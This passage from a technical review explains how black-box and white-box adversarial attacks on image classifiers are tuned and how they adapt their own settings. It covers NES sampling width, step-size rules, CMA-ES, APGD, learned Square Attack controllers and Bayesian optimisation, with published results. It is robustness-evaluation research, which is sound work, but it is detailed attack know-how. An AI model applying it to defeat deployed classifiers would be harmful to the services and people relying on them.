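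Noise in the scores is another reason to avoid very narrow widths. If each returned loss has an independent random error of size s, the slope measured from a pair of probes at width σ has an error of about s/(√2 σ). With s = 0.001, that error is about 0.7 at a width of 0.001 and 0.007 at a width of 0.1. *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise* (2025) reports that, in experiments outside adversarial attacks, narrow widths amplified the noise and wide ones added bias.

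Some defences add such noise on purpose. According to *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021), noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 is enough to make the sign of a measured slope almost random. An attacker could respond by sampling more widely, so testing this defence at one narrow width could overstate its strength. The defence of Javeri and colleagues is deterministic and alters the scores so that gradient estimates point the wrong way. Their proof that it slows such attacks assumes a constant step size and a sampling width below a certain threshold, so it does not cover an attacker who samples more widely.

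### Sharing queries between samples and steps

With a limit of Q queries, an attack that uses n samples per step can take only T = Q/n steps. More samples per step make each estimate less noisy but leave fewer steps.

A rough calculation suggests that, to a first approximation, only the total number of queries Q matters, not how they are split between n samples per step and T steps. Suppose the gradient estimate has the right sign for a given pixel value with probability ½ + p. NES makes poor estimates on images, so p is small and grows in proportion to √n. After T steps of size η, the pixel value has moved about 2pTη in the right direction, with a random spread of about η√T. The ratio of the two is 2p√T, which is proportional to √(nT), or √Q.

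The approximation fails if the gradient changes a lot during the run or if the pixel value reaches the edge of the perturbation budget. In the first case, more frequent steps work better. The approximation still helps explain how attacks with very different sample counts can all work. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (2026) uses 3 queries per step against a small MNIST network, while Li and colleagues use 300 against much larger ones.

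The same calculation gives a rule of thumb for the step size η. When the signs are nearly random, a pixel value moves about η√T from its starting point in T steps. With a step size of 0.01 and a budget ε of 0.05, it reaches the limit of the budget after about 25 steps, and the projection then starts to discard what earlier steps contributed. With a step size of 0.001, that would take about 2,500 steps, so a short run would leave much of the budget unused. Setting η = ε/√T is a reasonable compromise, which for a run of 100 steps gives a step size of a tenth of the budget.

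One published search found step sizes close to those the rule gives. In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) retuned NES for smaller perturbation budgets on ImageNet, with a limit of 10,000 queries and 100 samples per step. They chose a step size of 0.001 for a budget of 0.01, and 0.005 for a budget of 0.03. The rule gives 0.001 and 0.003, but they tried only three step sizes, so the agreement is loose. If they had kept the usual step size of 0.01 at the smallest budget, most pixels could only have taken their original value or one of the two limits of the allowed range.

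Momentum made little difference when Moon and colleagues tried values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in a targeted attack on Inception v3. The success rate stayed between 99.2% and 99.8%, and the mean number of queries between 16,284 and 16,977.

The number of steps can change which defence looks best. Li and colleagues plotted the success of NAttack against the number of steps for several CIFAR-10 models. NAttack eventually succeeded on every image against the undefended network and four defences. But success rose much more slowly against one of these defences, stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network. A test that stopped early would therefore have ranked it above the other four models.

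### Three widths, one million queries

*A Note on Hyperparameters in Black-Box Adversarial Examples* (Hayes, 2018) tests the sampling width most directly. Hayes ran PGD with estimated gradients on 1,000 ImageNet-like images from a 2017 competition. The target for each image was the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability. An attack succeeded if it reached that class within a budget of 0.05 and in fewer than one million queries.

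Hayes compared three kinds of random direction: Gaussian (NES), plus or minus one for each pixel value (SPSA, for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), and uniform between −1 and 1 (RDSA). He tested all three with paired probes, and also tested SPSA with the one-sided estimate, which compares each probe with the unaltered image. The table gives the success rate and the median number of queries.

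| Estimator | Width 0.01 | Width 0.001 | Width 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, two-sided | 100%, 14,815 | 100%, 17,723 | 100%, 20,222 |
| RDSA, two-sided | 100%, 13,719 | 100%, 18,564 | 100%, 19,635 |
| SPSA, two-sided | 100%, 14,586 | 100%, 17,442 | 100%, 19,916 |
| SPSA, one-sided | 9.88%, 50,206 | 91.59%, 23,816 | 99.89%, 10,244 |

Two-sided attacks succeeded on every image, at all three widths and with all three kinds of direction. The one-sided attack went from almost always failing to almost always succeeding as the width shrank by a factor of 100. At its best width, it was also the most efficient attack.

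The likely reason is the curvature of the loss. Write g for the gradient and H for the matrix of second derivatives. For a small width, the two estimates of the slope along a direction u are

$$\frac{F(x+\sigma u)-F(x)}{\sigma} \approx g\cdot u + \frac{\sigma}{2}\,u^\top H u, \qquad \frac{F(x+\sigma u)-F(x-\sigma u)}{2\sigma} \approx g\cdot u$$

Pairing the probes cancels the curvature term, which remains in the one-sided estimate. With SPSA directions, part of this term is the sum of the diagonal entries of H, which is the same for every direction. The estimate therefore adds the same weight to every random direction, whether or not that direction raises the loss, and a few dozen samples are too few to average out these extra terms.

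If typical slopes are about 1 and the diagonal of H sums to 1,000, the extra weight is 5 at a width of 0.01, 0.5 at 0.001 and 0.05 at 0.0001. It is much larger than the slope at 0.01 and hardly matters at 0.0001, which is the pattern in Hayes's results.

These results are good evidence against a blanket claim that NES is fragile. With paired probes, which the original attack also uses, changing the sampling width a hundredfold did not make the attack fail on any image.

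However, the limit of one million queries was high. As the width shrank from 0.01 to 0.0001, the median number of queries that two-sided NES needed rose by 36%. Under a limit of 15,000 queries, the widest setting would have succeeded on more than half of the images and the narrowest on fewer than half. Hayes also attacked a single unnamed network, mentioned no defence, and did not vary the sample count or the step size. All of his widths were 0.01 or less, which is too narrow in the rippled example.

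### When the best setting depends on the model

*Black-box Adversarial Example Generation with Normalizing Flows* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2020) lists separate NES settings for undefended and defended CIFAR-10 models. The sampling width is 0.1 with 50 samples per step for the undefended model, and 0.001 with 100 samples for three adversarially trained models. The step size is 0.01 throughout. Within 10,000 queries, NES succeeded on 99.5% of images against the undefended model and on 20–23% against the adversarially trained models, where white-box PGD succeeded on 46–48%.

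Dolatabadi and colleagues show no search behind the hundredfold difference in width, so it is weak evidence that the best value depends on the model. They may have taken their settings for defended models from Moon and colleagues, who had chosen the same values for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model.

The two widths may not be in the same units. For their untargeted ImageNet attacks, Moon and colleagues used a different implementation of NES, in which the width is called a "finite difference probe". They set it to 0.1 for a budget of 0.05 and to 1 for the smaller budgets. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every pixel value would make the image unrecognizable, so this implementation probably scales each random direction to a total length of 1. A probe of 1 would then change a typical pixel value by about 0.002. Copying a width from one paper into another program's settings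 could easily introduce an error of a factor of several hundred.

For the CIFAR-10 model, Moon and colleagues tuned NES by trying all 135 combinations of three widths, three sample counts, three step sizes and five momentum values. The best combination succeeded on only 29.5% of images within 20,000 queries, compared with 47.2% for white-box PGD and 48.0% for their own black-box attack, which does not estimate gradients. Tuned NES therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 18% of the images. The best step size and momentum were the largest they tried, so values outside the tested range may work better.

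Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients*, chose the width separately for each model. Their defence turns a network's internal features into bits and multiplies them by a secret random matrix, using an optical device that they simulated for the black-box tests. If a probe is so small that it flips none of the bits, the scores do not change at all and the measured slope is zero. There is thus a clear reason to expect this model to need wider sampling than an ordinary one. (The k-winners-take-all defence, which a later section covers, also makes the loss jagged.)

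They tried widths of 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 and kept the best for each model and dataset, but did not report which widths those were. At the full limit of 15,000 queries, the defence lowered the success of NES by about 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about 1 on CIFAR-100. Choosing a width for each model and dataset is better practice than using one for everything, but the narrowest width they tried was 50 times the original attack's default of 0.001. Because they did not try that default, the tuned attack could be weaker than the untuned one, particularly against the undefended network.

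In a related kind of attack, the best sampling width differed between models. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) used full access to one network to average its gradients at random points around the image, then tested whether the resulting adversarial examples also fooled other networks. The best width was about 15 on the 0–255 pixel scale (0.06 on a 0–1 scale) for examples built on ResNet-18, and about 20 (0.08) for those built on DenseNet-161. Success fell when the width was too small to smooth the loss or so large that it distorted the gradient. These values need not carry over to NES, because they are for fooling other networks with exact gradients, but the trade-off is the same.

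The choice of sampling width can depend as much on the attacker's goal as on the model. Yan, Wei and Li (2020), in *Sparse Black-box Video Attack with Reinforcement Learning*, attacked video classifiers that return only the top class and its score. They used a width of 0.001 for untargeted attacks and 0.000001 for targeted ones. As in the partial-information attack on images, a targeted attack has to keep the target class in the classifier's output throughout, and wide probes would too often push it out.

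Benchmarks tend to use the same settings for every model. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) ran NES with a sampling width of 0.001 and 100 samples. It ran NAttack with a step size of 0.02 and 100 samples, whereas Li and colleagues had used a step size of 0.008 and 300 samples.

### The cost of a wrong value

Moon and colleagues argue that attacks based on gradient estimates are generally sensitive to their settings, because they must estimate the gradient's direction from few queries. They tested this on Bandits, the attack from *Prior Convictions*, by varying its exploration, probe size and tile size on ImageNet. Its success rate and query count varied more than those of their own attack, whose only setting is the initial block size.

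The comparison was uneven because they varied two of the Bandits settings by a factor of 100 but their own block size by only a factor of 4. They also left out NES, although Hayes's results suggest that two-sided NES would have done better than Bandits, at least with a generous query limit. Their targeted experiments are more informative. For targeted attacks on ImageNet, they ended up running Bandits with a step size of 0.001 and a second learning rate of 1, compared with 0.01 and 100 for the untargeted attack.

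In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) measured how much worse white-box attacks perform with poor settings on six models, five of them defended. They compared PGD, their own attacks and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the model. As a baseline, they ran eight settings five times each and kept the best result for each image.

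Using one setting per model instead of eight, but still five runs, lowered every attack's performance by only about 4%. Using one setting and one run lowered it by 15–19%. Repeating the attack therefore helped more than trying other settings, provided that the one setting suited the model. The 4% overstates the value of trying other settings, because the baseline had 40 attempts per image and the reduced version had only five.

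When Brendel and colleagues used one setting for all six models, their own attacks lost no further performance, but Carlini–Wagner lost another 16%. Moving its learning rate a factor of ten away from the best value reduced its performance by almost 50%, and larger changes made it fail completely. Changing the main setting of their own attacks by a factor of 100 in either direction reduced performance by less than 15%.

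PGD was less sensitive than Carlini–Wagner, but its performance fell sharply when the step size was too small. This may be partly because T steps of size η can change a pixel value by at most Tη, so PGD cannot reach the edge of the allowed region if Tη is less than the budget.

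## Can an attack adjust its own settings while it runs?

A tester can look for good settings by running the attack many times, but a single run also gives some evidence about whether its settings are good. If hardly any steps raise the loss, the steps are probably too long. If nearly all do, longer steps would probably make faster progress. Evolution strategies, the family of optimisation methods that includes NES, have used rules based on this idea since the 1960s, and many attacks now include them.

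### The one-fifth success rule

The simplest evolution strategy, the (1+1)-ES, keeps one current point m and tries one new point at a time. It draws a vector X of standard normal random numbers, evaluates the loss at m + σX, and moves there if the loss is at least as good as before. The sampling width σ is also the step size, so the attacker does not have to match a separate step size to the sampling width.

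Every trial changes σ. In the version that Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack*, turned into an attack, a success doubles σ and a failure multiplies it by 2^(−1/4), or about 0.84. Suppose that an attacker wants to raise F(z) = −(z − 3)², which is highest at z = 3, and starts at m = 0 with σ = 0.5:

| Trial | m | σ | X | New point | Its loss | Result | Next σ |
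|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 | −6.76 | success | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.1 | 1.50 | −2.25 | success | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.00 | −0.5 | 0.50 | −6.25 | failure | 1.68 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 1.68 | 1.2 | 3.52 | −0.27 | success | 3.36 |
| 5 | 3.52 | 3.36 | 0.6 | 5.54 | −6.43 | failure | 2.83 |
| 6 | 3.52 | 2.83 | −0.9 | 0.97 | −4.11 | failure | 2.38 |

The starting width σ is small for a distance of 3, and it quadruples after two successes. By the fifth trial the point is close to the top, so long steps overshoot and σ starts to shrink.

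Four failures exactly cancel one success, so σ holds steady when one trial in five succeeds. This fraction is a compromise between the best success rates for two simple test functions. Ingo Rechenberg, one of the inventors of evolution strategies, found that progress was fastest at about 18% on one and 27% on the other. Like separable NES, the rule uses only the order of the losses, so their scale does not matter.

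### Log-normal self-adaptation, cumulative step-size adaptation and CMA-ES

Log-normal self-adaptation gives each sample k its own width:

$$\sigma_k = \sigma\,e^{\tau \xi_k}, \qquad z_k = m + \sigma_k u_k$$

where ξ_k is a standard normal random number and τ is a constant. The best sample passes on both its position and its width, so widths that tend to produce good samples survive. A usual value of τ is about 1/√d, where d is the number of pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image that is 0.018, which means that a typical change in width is less than 2%. Even if every generation brought an increase of that size, the width would need almost 130 generations to grow tenfold. With 50 samples per generation, that is more than 6,000 queries.

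Cumulative step-size adaptation uses the recent movements of the centre m. If several steps in a row pointed the same way, one longer step could have replaced them, and if they cancelled each other out, they were too long. The strategy keeps a fading sum of recent steps, called an evolution path. When the width is the same in every direction, the updates are

$$p \leftarrow (1-c)\,p + \sqrt{c(2-c)\mu_w}\;\frac{m_{\text{new}} - m_{\text{old}}}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma \leftarrow \sigma \exp\!\Big(\frac{c}{D}\Big(\frac{\|p\|}{\mathbb{E}\|u\|} - 1\Big)\Big)$$

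The constant c controls how fast old steps fade, D damps the changes in σ, and μ_w depends on how the strategy weights its samples. 𝔼‖u‖ is the average length of a standard normal vector, about √d. Random steps in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the path has about this length and σ stays where it is. A longer path increases σ and a shorter one reduces it.

CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, combines this rule with a search distribution that can stretch in some directions and narrow in others. Each generation has four steps:

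1. Draw a batch of samples from a Gaussian with centre m and covariance σ²C.
2. Rank them by loss and move m to a weighted average of the best.
3. Update the matrix C.
4. Update σ from the evolution path.

In the outline by Meunier and colleagues, the third step is

$$C \leftarrow (1-c)\,C + \frac{c}{b}\,p_c p_c^\top + c\Big(1-\frac{1}{b}\Big)\sum_i w_i\,y_i y_i^\top$$

Here y_i is the displacement of the i-th best sample from the old centre, divided by σ, w_i is its weight, p_c is a second evolution path, and c and b are constants. The middle term stretches the distribution along the recent direction of progress, and the last term stretches it towards the samples that did best. Wierstra and colleagues explain that, without the evolution paths, this update is close to the one that natural evolution strategies derive from the natural gradient. CMA-ES can therefore be seen as a relative of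 the full NES algorithm, which the NES attack uses in simplified form.

The full covariance matrix is too large for full-size images, so attackers either keep only its diagonal, as separable NES does, or search over a coarse grid of tiles and enlarge the result.

### Adaptation sampling

A NES that learns its widths still needs a learning rate for them. Wierstra and colleagues adjust that rate during the run with a method they call adaptation sampling. After each batch, the algorithm works out what the search distribution θ′ would have been if the last update had used a rate 1.5 times as large. It does not spend any queries on samples from θ′. Instead, it reweights the samples it already has from the actual distribution θ:

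$$w'_k = \frac{\pi(z_k \mid \theta')}{\pi(z_k \mid \theta)}$$

A Mann–Whitney test, which compares two groups by rank, then checks whether the reweighted samples are better. If the confidence is at least ½ − 1/(3(d + 1)), the learning rate rises by 10%, up to a maximum of 1. Otherwise it moves a tenth of the way back to its starting value.

On a simple bowl-shaped function in ten dimensions, the method raised the rate quickly. It also did well on the Rosenbrock function, which has a long curved valley. A fixed rate of 0.5 failed on that function. The method's rate rose at first, dropped while the search followed the valley floor, and rose again near the optimum.

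The test is harder to use on images. Wierstra and colleagues warn that it becomes inconclusive if the two distributions differ too much, and a small change is enough to cause this in many dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a 10% change in width typically makes the weights of two samples differ by a factor of hundreds, and a few samples dominate the comparison.

### Feedback in attacks on images

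The code that Ilyas and colleagues released for their 2018 NES attack uses a much simpler rule. If the loss is no better than it was several steps earlier, the attack halves the step size, down to a fixed minimum. This helps when the step is too long, but the rule cannot lengthen a step that starts too short.

Attacks that see only the model's label have no loss to follow, but they can count successes. The Boundary attack starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and walks towards the original, accepting only images that the model still gets wrong. When too few trials succeed it shortens its step towards the original, and when many succeed it lengthens it. The Evolutionary attack, which takes the same kind of walk, updates its step setting μ after every 30 trials:

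$$\mu \leftarrow \mu\,\exp(p - 0.2)$$

where p is the share of trials that succeeded. With no successes, μ shrinks by 18%. With six, it stays the same, and with 30 it more than doubles. This is a smoother form of the one-fifth rule.

Fu, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks*, describe both rules and use a similar one in AutoDA, a system that searches for new attacks of this type. AutoDA generated about 125 billion short random programs for proposing the next image and kept the best two. The search did not cover the feedback rule, which the researchers wrote by hand. After each trial, with k = 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the rule updates a running success rate p and the step setting s:

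$$p \leftarrow 0.95\,p + 0.05\,k, \qquad s \leftarrow s\,[f(p)]^{1/10}$$

The function f rises in two straight lines, from 0.5 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 0.25, and then to 1.5 at p = 1, so the target success rate is one in four. Near that target, one trial changes s by only about 0.25%, whereas a single success in the (1+1)-ES doubles σ. Fu and colleagues found that feedback tends to overshoot at the beginning of a walk, when success is common, so they switched it off in the first 100-trial test of each program.

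On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the best AutoDA program succeeded on 57.4% of images within 20,000 queries, compared with 49.4% for the Evolutionary attack and 43.1% for the Boundary attack. All three adapt their steps in much the same way, so most of the difference probably comes from how they propose images. Sign-OPT, which optimises a search direction instead of taking a random walk, reached 60.3%.

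Tajima and Ono (2024), in *EvolBA*, combine the walk along the boundary with a diagonal version of CMA-ES. The samples determine a direction of movement, and the first step to try in generation t has length

$$\xi_t = \frac{\|m_t - x\|}{\sqrt{t}}$$

where x is the original image. If the model classifies the new point correctly, EvolBA halves the step until it no longer does. It then moves towards the original by binary search. If the result is farther from the original than before, it halves the step and tries again, at most three times.

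Within 30,000 queries, EvolBA found smaller changes on average than the Boundary attack on all four ImageNet networks tested. It also beat HopSkipJump, an attack that estimates the direction of the boundary from labels, on three of them. The exception was ResNet-50, where HopSkipJump's average ℓ2 distance was 3.07 and EvolBA's was 3.52.

### APGD halves its step at checkpoints

APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack, has exact gradients and needs no sampling width. It adapts only the step size, which starts at 2ε, long enough to carry a pixel value from one edge of the allowed range to the other. Croce and Hein fix the points in the run at which the step may shrink. For a run of N iterations, checkpoint j comes at iteration ⌈p_j N⌉, where

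$$p_0 = 0, \quad p_1 = 0.22, \quad p_{j+1} = p_j + \max(p_j - p_{j-1} - 0.03,\; 0.06)$$

With AutoAttack's 100 iterations, the checkpoints come at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss.
- APGD did not halve the step at the previous checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

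After halving the step size, the attack returns to the point with the highest loss so far and continues from there. If it halves the step size at every checkpoint, the final step size is ε/128. The gaps between checkpoints get shorter, so APGD explores with large steps for a long time before it settles on one area.

The 75% target is much higher than one-fifth because a gradient step points in a direction that increases the loss, so it should usually succeed if it is short enough. A small random step on a smooth loss succeeds only about half the time.

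Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. The PGD versions used three fixed step sizes (ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε), each with and without momentum. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the best single version of PGD, which used momentum and a step size of ε/4. With the difference of logits ratio loss, the averages were 48.53% and 50.47%. Adapting the step size therefore lowered measured robust accuracy by about one or two percentage points on average, compared with a well-chosen fixed step size.

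The exceptions, where a fixed step beats APGD, are mostly defences that obfuscate gradients. On one CIFAR-10 defence, PGD with a constant step of 2ε and the cross-entropy loss left 62.52% robust accuracy, while APGD left 69.36%. Croce and Hein suggest that PGD with such large steps acts as an informed random search, which suits a loss surface where gradients are a poor guide. APGD starts with the same step but shortens it when too few steps succeed, and shorter steps were worse on this defence. On another model, the constant step of 2ε left 48.83% and APGD left 43.30%, so a tester could not use the large step everywhere.

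### Do adaptive evolution strategies make stronger attacks?

*Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (Qiu, Custode and Iacca, 2021) compares NES, CMA-ES and a (1+1)-ES that uses the one-fifth rule as attacks on three undefended ImageNet networks. Each attack varied a 32 × 32 colour pattern, enlarged it to 224 × 224 pixels and added it to the image. The limit was 10,000 queries, and the perturbation budget was 0.05 unless the table gives another value. The table shows the share of images on which each attack succeeded.

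| Task | (1+1)-ES | NES | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, untargeted | 80.24% | 94.86% | 100% |
| Inception-v3, untargeted | 69.52% | 86.94% | 98.91% |
| ResNet-50, untargeted | 70.68% | 89.83% | 99.87% |
| ResNet-50, untargeted, ε = 0.01 | 22.13% | 35.70% | 83.53% |
| ResNet-50, targeted | 6.22% | 4.24% | 77.09% |

CMA-ES did best in every comparison, by the widest margin on the hard tasks. Results on the easy tasks are weak evidence about the algorithms, because random patterns often fooled the networks immediately. On VGG-16, the median number of queries was 3 for all three attacks.

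The results do not isolate the effect of adaptation. The (1+1)-ES adapted its step size and still did worse than NES with fixed settings on every untargeted task. Its successful attacks on ResNet-50 at the standard budget took only 88.5 queries on average, so it seems to have either succeeded quickly or got stuck. NES ran with a population of one and a single group of settings, whereas the attack of Ilyas and colleagues used about 50 probes per step. CMA-ES had a population of 25, and Qiu and colleagues think this may explain its lead. They did not test any adversarially trained models.

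Meunier and colleagues had much more success with a (1+1)-ES, which fooled Inception-v3 on 97.3% of images under the same budget and query limit. Their version drew its steps from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces very long jumps. It also used a tanh function to keep the perturbation within the budget, whereas Qiu and colleagues cut off values that were too large. Full CMA-ES reached 99.2%. All of these runs used the default parameters of Nevergrad, a software library for optimisation without gradients.

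The differences were larger for targeted attacks with a limit of 100,000 queries, where the (1+1)-ES reached 83.2%, diagonal CMA-ES 94.0% and full CMA-ES 100%. Learning the shape of the distribution seems to help most when the task is hard. But on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, Moon and colleagues' attack, which has no sampling width or step size to adapt, did slightly better than the best evolution strategy.

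### From a fixed schedule to a learned controller

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) searches at random, without estimating gradients or adapting to its own success. The ℓ∞ version begins by adding random vertical stripes to the image. At each query it picks a random square and a colour, and shifts each colour channel in that square to the upper or lower limit of the budget. It keeps the change only if the loss improves.

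The size of the square acts as a step size and shrinks on a set schedule. A square covers a fraction p of the image, and in a run of 10,000 queries the attack halves p at queries 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. Andriushchenko and colleagues rescale this schedule for other query limits. They describe the initial p as the only free parameter.

AutoAttack stops at 5,000 queries but uses the same timetable without compressing it. It starts at p = 0.8 and ends before the last two halvings, so the squares on a CIFAR-10 image shrink from 29 pixels wide to 4. On one adversarially trained model, robust accuracy after 5,000 queries was 53.6% with AutoAttack's timetable and 50.8% with the compressed one, which started at p = 0.3.

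Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (2021), replaced the timetable with a small neural network that chooses the size of each square during the attack. This controller receives two numbers. One encodes how far the run has got, as log₂(t/T + 1) for query t, with T = 5,000. The other is a running success rate:

$$R_t = \gamma R_{t-1} + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{r_t}{0.25}, \qquad R_0 = 1$$

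where r_t is 1 if the last square improved the loss and 0 if it did not, and γ sets how quickly old results fade. The controller outputs one number s′, which the attack converts into a width in pixels between 1 and the maximum s_max:

$$s = 1 + \frac{s_{\max} - 1}{1 + e^{-s'}}$$

It then rounds the result. The network has two hidden layers of ten units each, so only 151 numbers define the whole rule.

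A second controller chooses the square's colour from eight options, since each of the three colour channels can go up or down. For each colour, the controller receives the time and the recent success rate of squares in that colour, and outputs a score that determines how often the attack picks that colour. Every colour keeps a minimum probability, so the attack never stops trying any of them. The position of the square remains random.

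Yatsura and colleagues trained both controllers on one adversarially trained ResNet18 and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 1,000 queries per image. White-box access to this model let them compute how a small change in the controllers' weights would affect the loss after the next square. Square widths are whole numbers and have no gradient, so training used squares with continuous widths. The training rewarded immediate gains in the loss because gradients through hundreds of steps would have been too noisy. A controller trained this way might miss squares that only help later.

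Once trained, the controllers need only the scores that Square Attack already reads. The researchers froze the controllers and used them to attack 16 other robust CIFAR-10 models as black boxes. The table shows how much lower robust accuracy was, in percentage points, with the controllers than with the better of the two hand-made timetables at each query limit.

| Query limit | Mean reduction | Range over 16 models |
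|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.29 | 3.1 to 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.87 | 2.7 to 5.4 |
| 2,500 | 1.63 | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.38 | −0.1 to 1.0 |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 20% is far larger than the improvement on these defended models. The largest reductions in the share of images that survived came from targeted attacks on undefended ImageNet networks. On ResNet-50, with 2,500 queries, 62.5% of images survived the attack with a single hand-made schedule, and 27.8% survived when the controllers chose the settings. The controllers were not trained on ImageNet, so what they learned was not specific to small images.

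The learned rule resembles the classical ones. Squares shrink over time, but more slowly when many of them succeed. On one model, the colour controller picked black and white about 18% of the time each, compared with 12.5% for a uniform choice. Most of the benefit came from the size controller. On another model, the size controller alone reduced robust accuracy at 500 queries from 80.0% to 76.9%, and adding the colour controller made no further difference.

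Some of the gain may come from a better average timetable rather than from adapting to each image, since the controller also receives the time as an input. The gain nearly vanishes at 5,000 queries, when even a slow timetable has had enough queries to achieve almost the same result. The learned controller therefore makes a clear difference for a service that limits queries, but matters much less for a worst-case robustness test. On one of the 16 models, the learned attack left 49.8% robust accuracy after 5,000 queries, while the full AutoAttack ensemble left 43.21%.

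### What "parameter-free" leaves to choose

Each of these rules has its own constants and starting values. APGD needs an initial step size, a success threshold, a momentum value and three numbers for the checkpoints, all of which Croce and Hein chose in advance.

Good starting values can depend on the task. For Square Attack, Andriushchenko and colleagues suggested an initial p of 0.3 for CIFAR-10, 0.05 for untargeted attacks on ImageNet and 0.01 for targeted ones. Fu and colleagues started AutoDA's step setting at 0.01 on CIFAR-10 but had to reduce it to 0.001 on ImageNet, because at 0.01 its programs proposed images no closer to the original and the walk could not begin.

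EvolBA shows that an adaptive attack can do much worse when its starting width is badly chosen. Tajima and Ono tried seven starting widths on ten images, with 30,000 queries each. The average ℓ2 distance from the original was 2.37 at a width of 0.001, at most 2.62 at smaller widths, and 60.51 at a width of 1. The shape of the distribution could hardly adapt in these runs. At the recommended learning rates, each generation replaced less than 0.01% of the covariance matrix, and the query limit allowed fewer than 770 generations of 39 samples, so at least 93% of the weight stayed on the starting matrix.

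Tajima and Ono then chose a main learning rate more than 1,000 times the recommended one and a population three times as large. They made all these choices on one network, VGG19, and kept them for the other three. Calling an adaptive attack "parameter-free" likewise means that its constants were chosen in advance and are not tuned for each model. To find constants that suit a particular model, a tester has to compare complete runs.

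## How does Bayesian optimisation search over attack settings?

Each choice of settings takes a complete attack run to test, which is slow, so a tester usually has time for only a few dozen runs per model. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next settings to try. Mura and colleagues used this method to tune a white-box attack in HO-FMN, and the measured robust accuracy of some defended models fell by three or four percentage points.

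### A search inside a search

Tuning an attack means solving two optimisation problems, one inside the other. The inner problem is the attack itself, which looks for a perturbation of a single image. In the outer problem, the tester looks for the settings with which the attack does best over a whole set of images. Suppose that the attack looks for the smallest change that fools the model, and write δ_h(x) for the change it finds for image x with settings h. The outer problem is then

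$$\min_h\; Q(h), \qquad Q(h) = \underset{x \in T}{\mathrm{median}}\; \|\delta_h(x)\|$$

where T is a set of tuning images. For an attack with a fixed budget, Q(h) could be the robust accuracy on T.

On a CIFAR-10 image, the inner problem has 3,072 unknowns, but a white-box attacker has the gradient and can take hundreds of quick steps. The outer problem may have only five unknowns, but it has no usable gradient, and the tester has to attack every image in T to compute a single value of Q. Even a coarse grid, with five values for each of five settings, requires attacking the whole set 3,125 times.

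Some choices of Q make the search easier than others. Robust accuracy on 100 tuning images moves in steps of one percentage point, so many different settings get the same score, and the scores don't show which of them is closer to a better setting. The median distance changes with almost any adjustment to the settings.

The search also depends on whether each setting is sampled on a linear or a logarithmic scale. Plausible sampling widths and step sizes span several powers of ten. If a search draws widths evenly between 0.0001 and 0.1, about 90% of them are above 0.01. Drawing the logarithm of the width evenly puts a third of the trials in each power of ten.

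### Gaussian-process regression

The usual statistical model for Q is a Gaussian process. Its main assumption is that similar settings give similar results, and a function called the kernel specifies how similar. A common choice is the Matérn kernel:

$$k(h, h') = \theta_0^2\, e^{-\sqrt{5}\,r}\Big(1 + \sqrt{5}\,r + \tfrac{5}{3}r^2\Big), \qquad r^2 = \sum_i \frac{(h_i - h'_i)^2}{\theta_i^2}$$

Here r is the distance between two groups of settings, with each setting measured in units of its own length scale θ_i. The overall variance of the results is θ₀². The correlation between two results is 0.83 at a distance of 0.5, 0.52 at a distance of 1, and 0.14 at a distance of 2.

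After t trials, let y be the list of results, with their average subtracted. Let K be the t × t matrix of kernel values between the settings tried, and k(h) the list of kernel values between those settings and a new candidate h. The Gaussian process predicts a bell curve for the result at h, with mean and variance

$$\mu(h) = k(h)^\top (K + \nu^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad s^2(h) = k(h,h) - k(h)^\top (K + \nu^2 I)^{-1} k(h)$$

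The term ν² allows for noise, since an attack with random starts or random probes gives a slightly different result each time.

For example, suppose that θ₀ is 1 and a single noiseless trial gave a result 2 units worse than average. That result is quite informative about a candidate at a distance of 0.5, for which the model predicts a result 1.7 units worse than average, with a standard deviation of 0.56. At a distance of 2, the trial has almost no effect on the prediction, which is 0.3 units worse than average with a standard deviation of 0.99.

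The search also fits the length scales to the data, by choosing the values that maximise the probability of the observed results, called the marginal likelihood. If the momentum hardly affects the results, for instance, its length scale becomes long and the search stops using trials to explore it.

### Expected improvement

The search still needs a rule for choosing the next trial. Always taking the candidate with the best predicted mean would keep it close to settings it has already tried, and always taking the most uncertain candidate would waste trials in hopeless regions. Expected improvement combines the two considerations. If Q_best is the lowest result so far, a trial at h improves on it by Q_best − Q(h) when that is positive, and by nothing otherwise. The average of this improvement over the predicted bell curve has a closed form:

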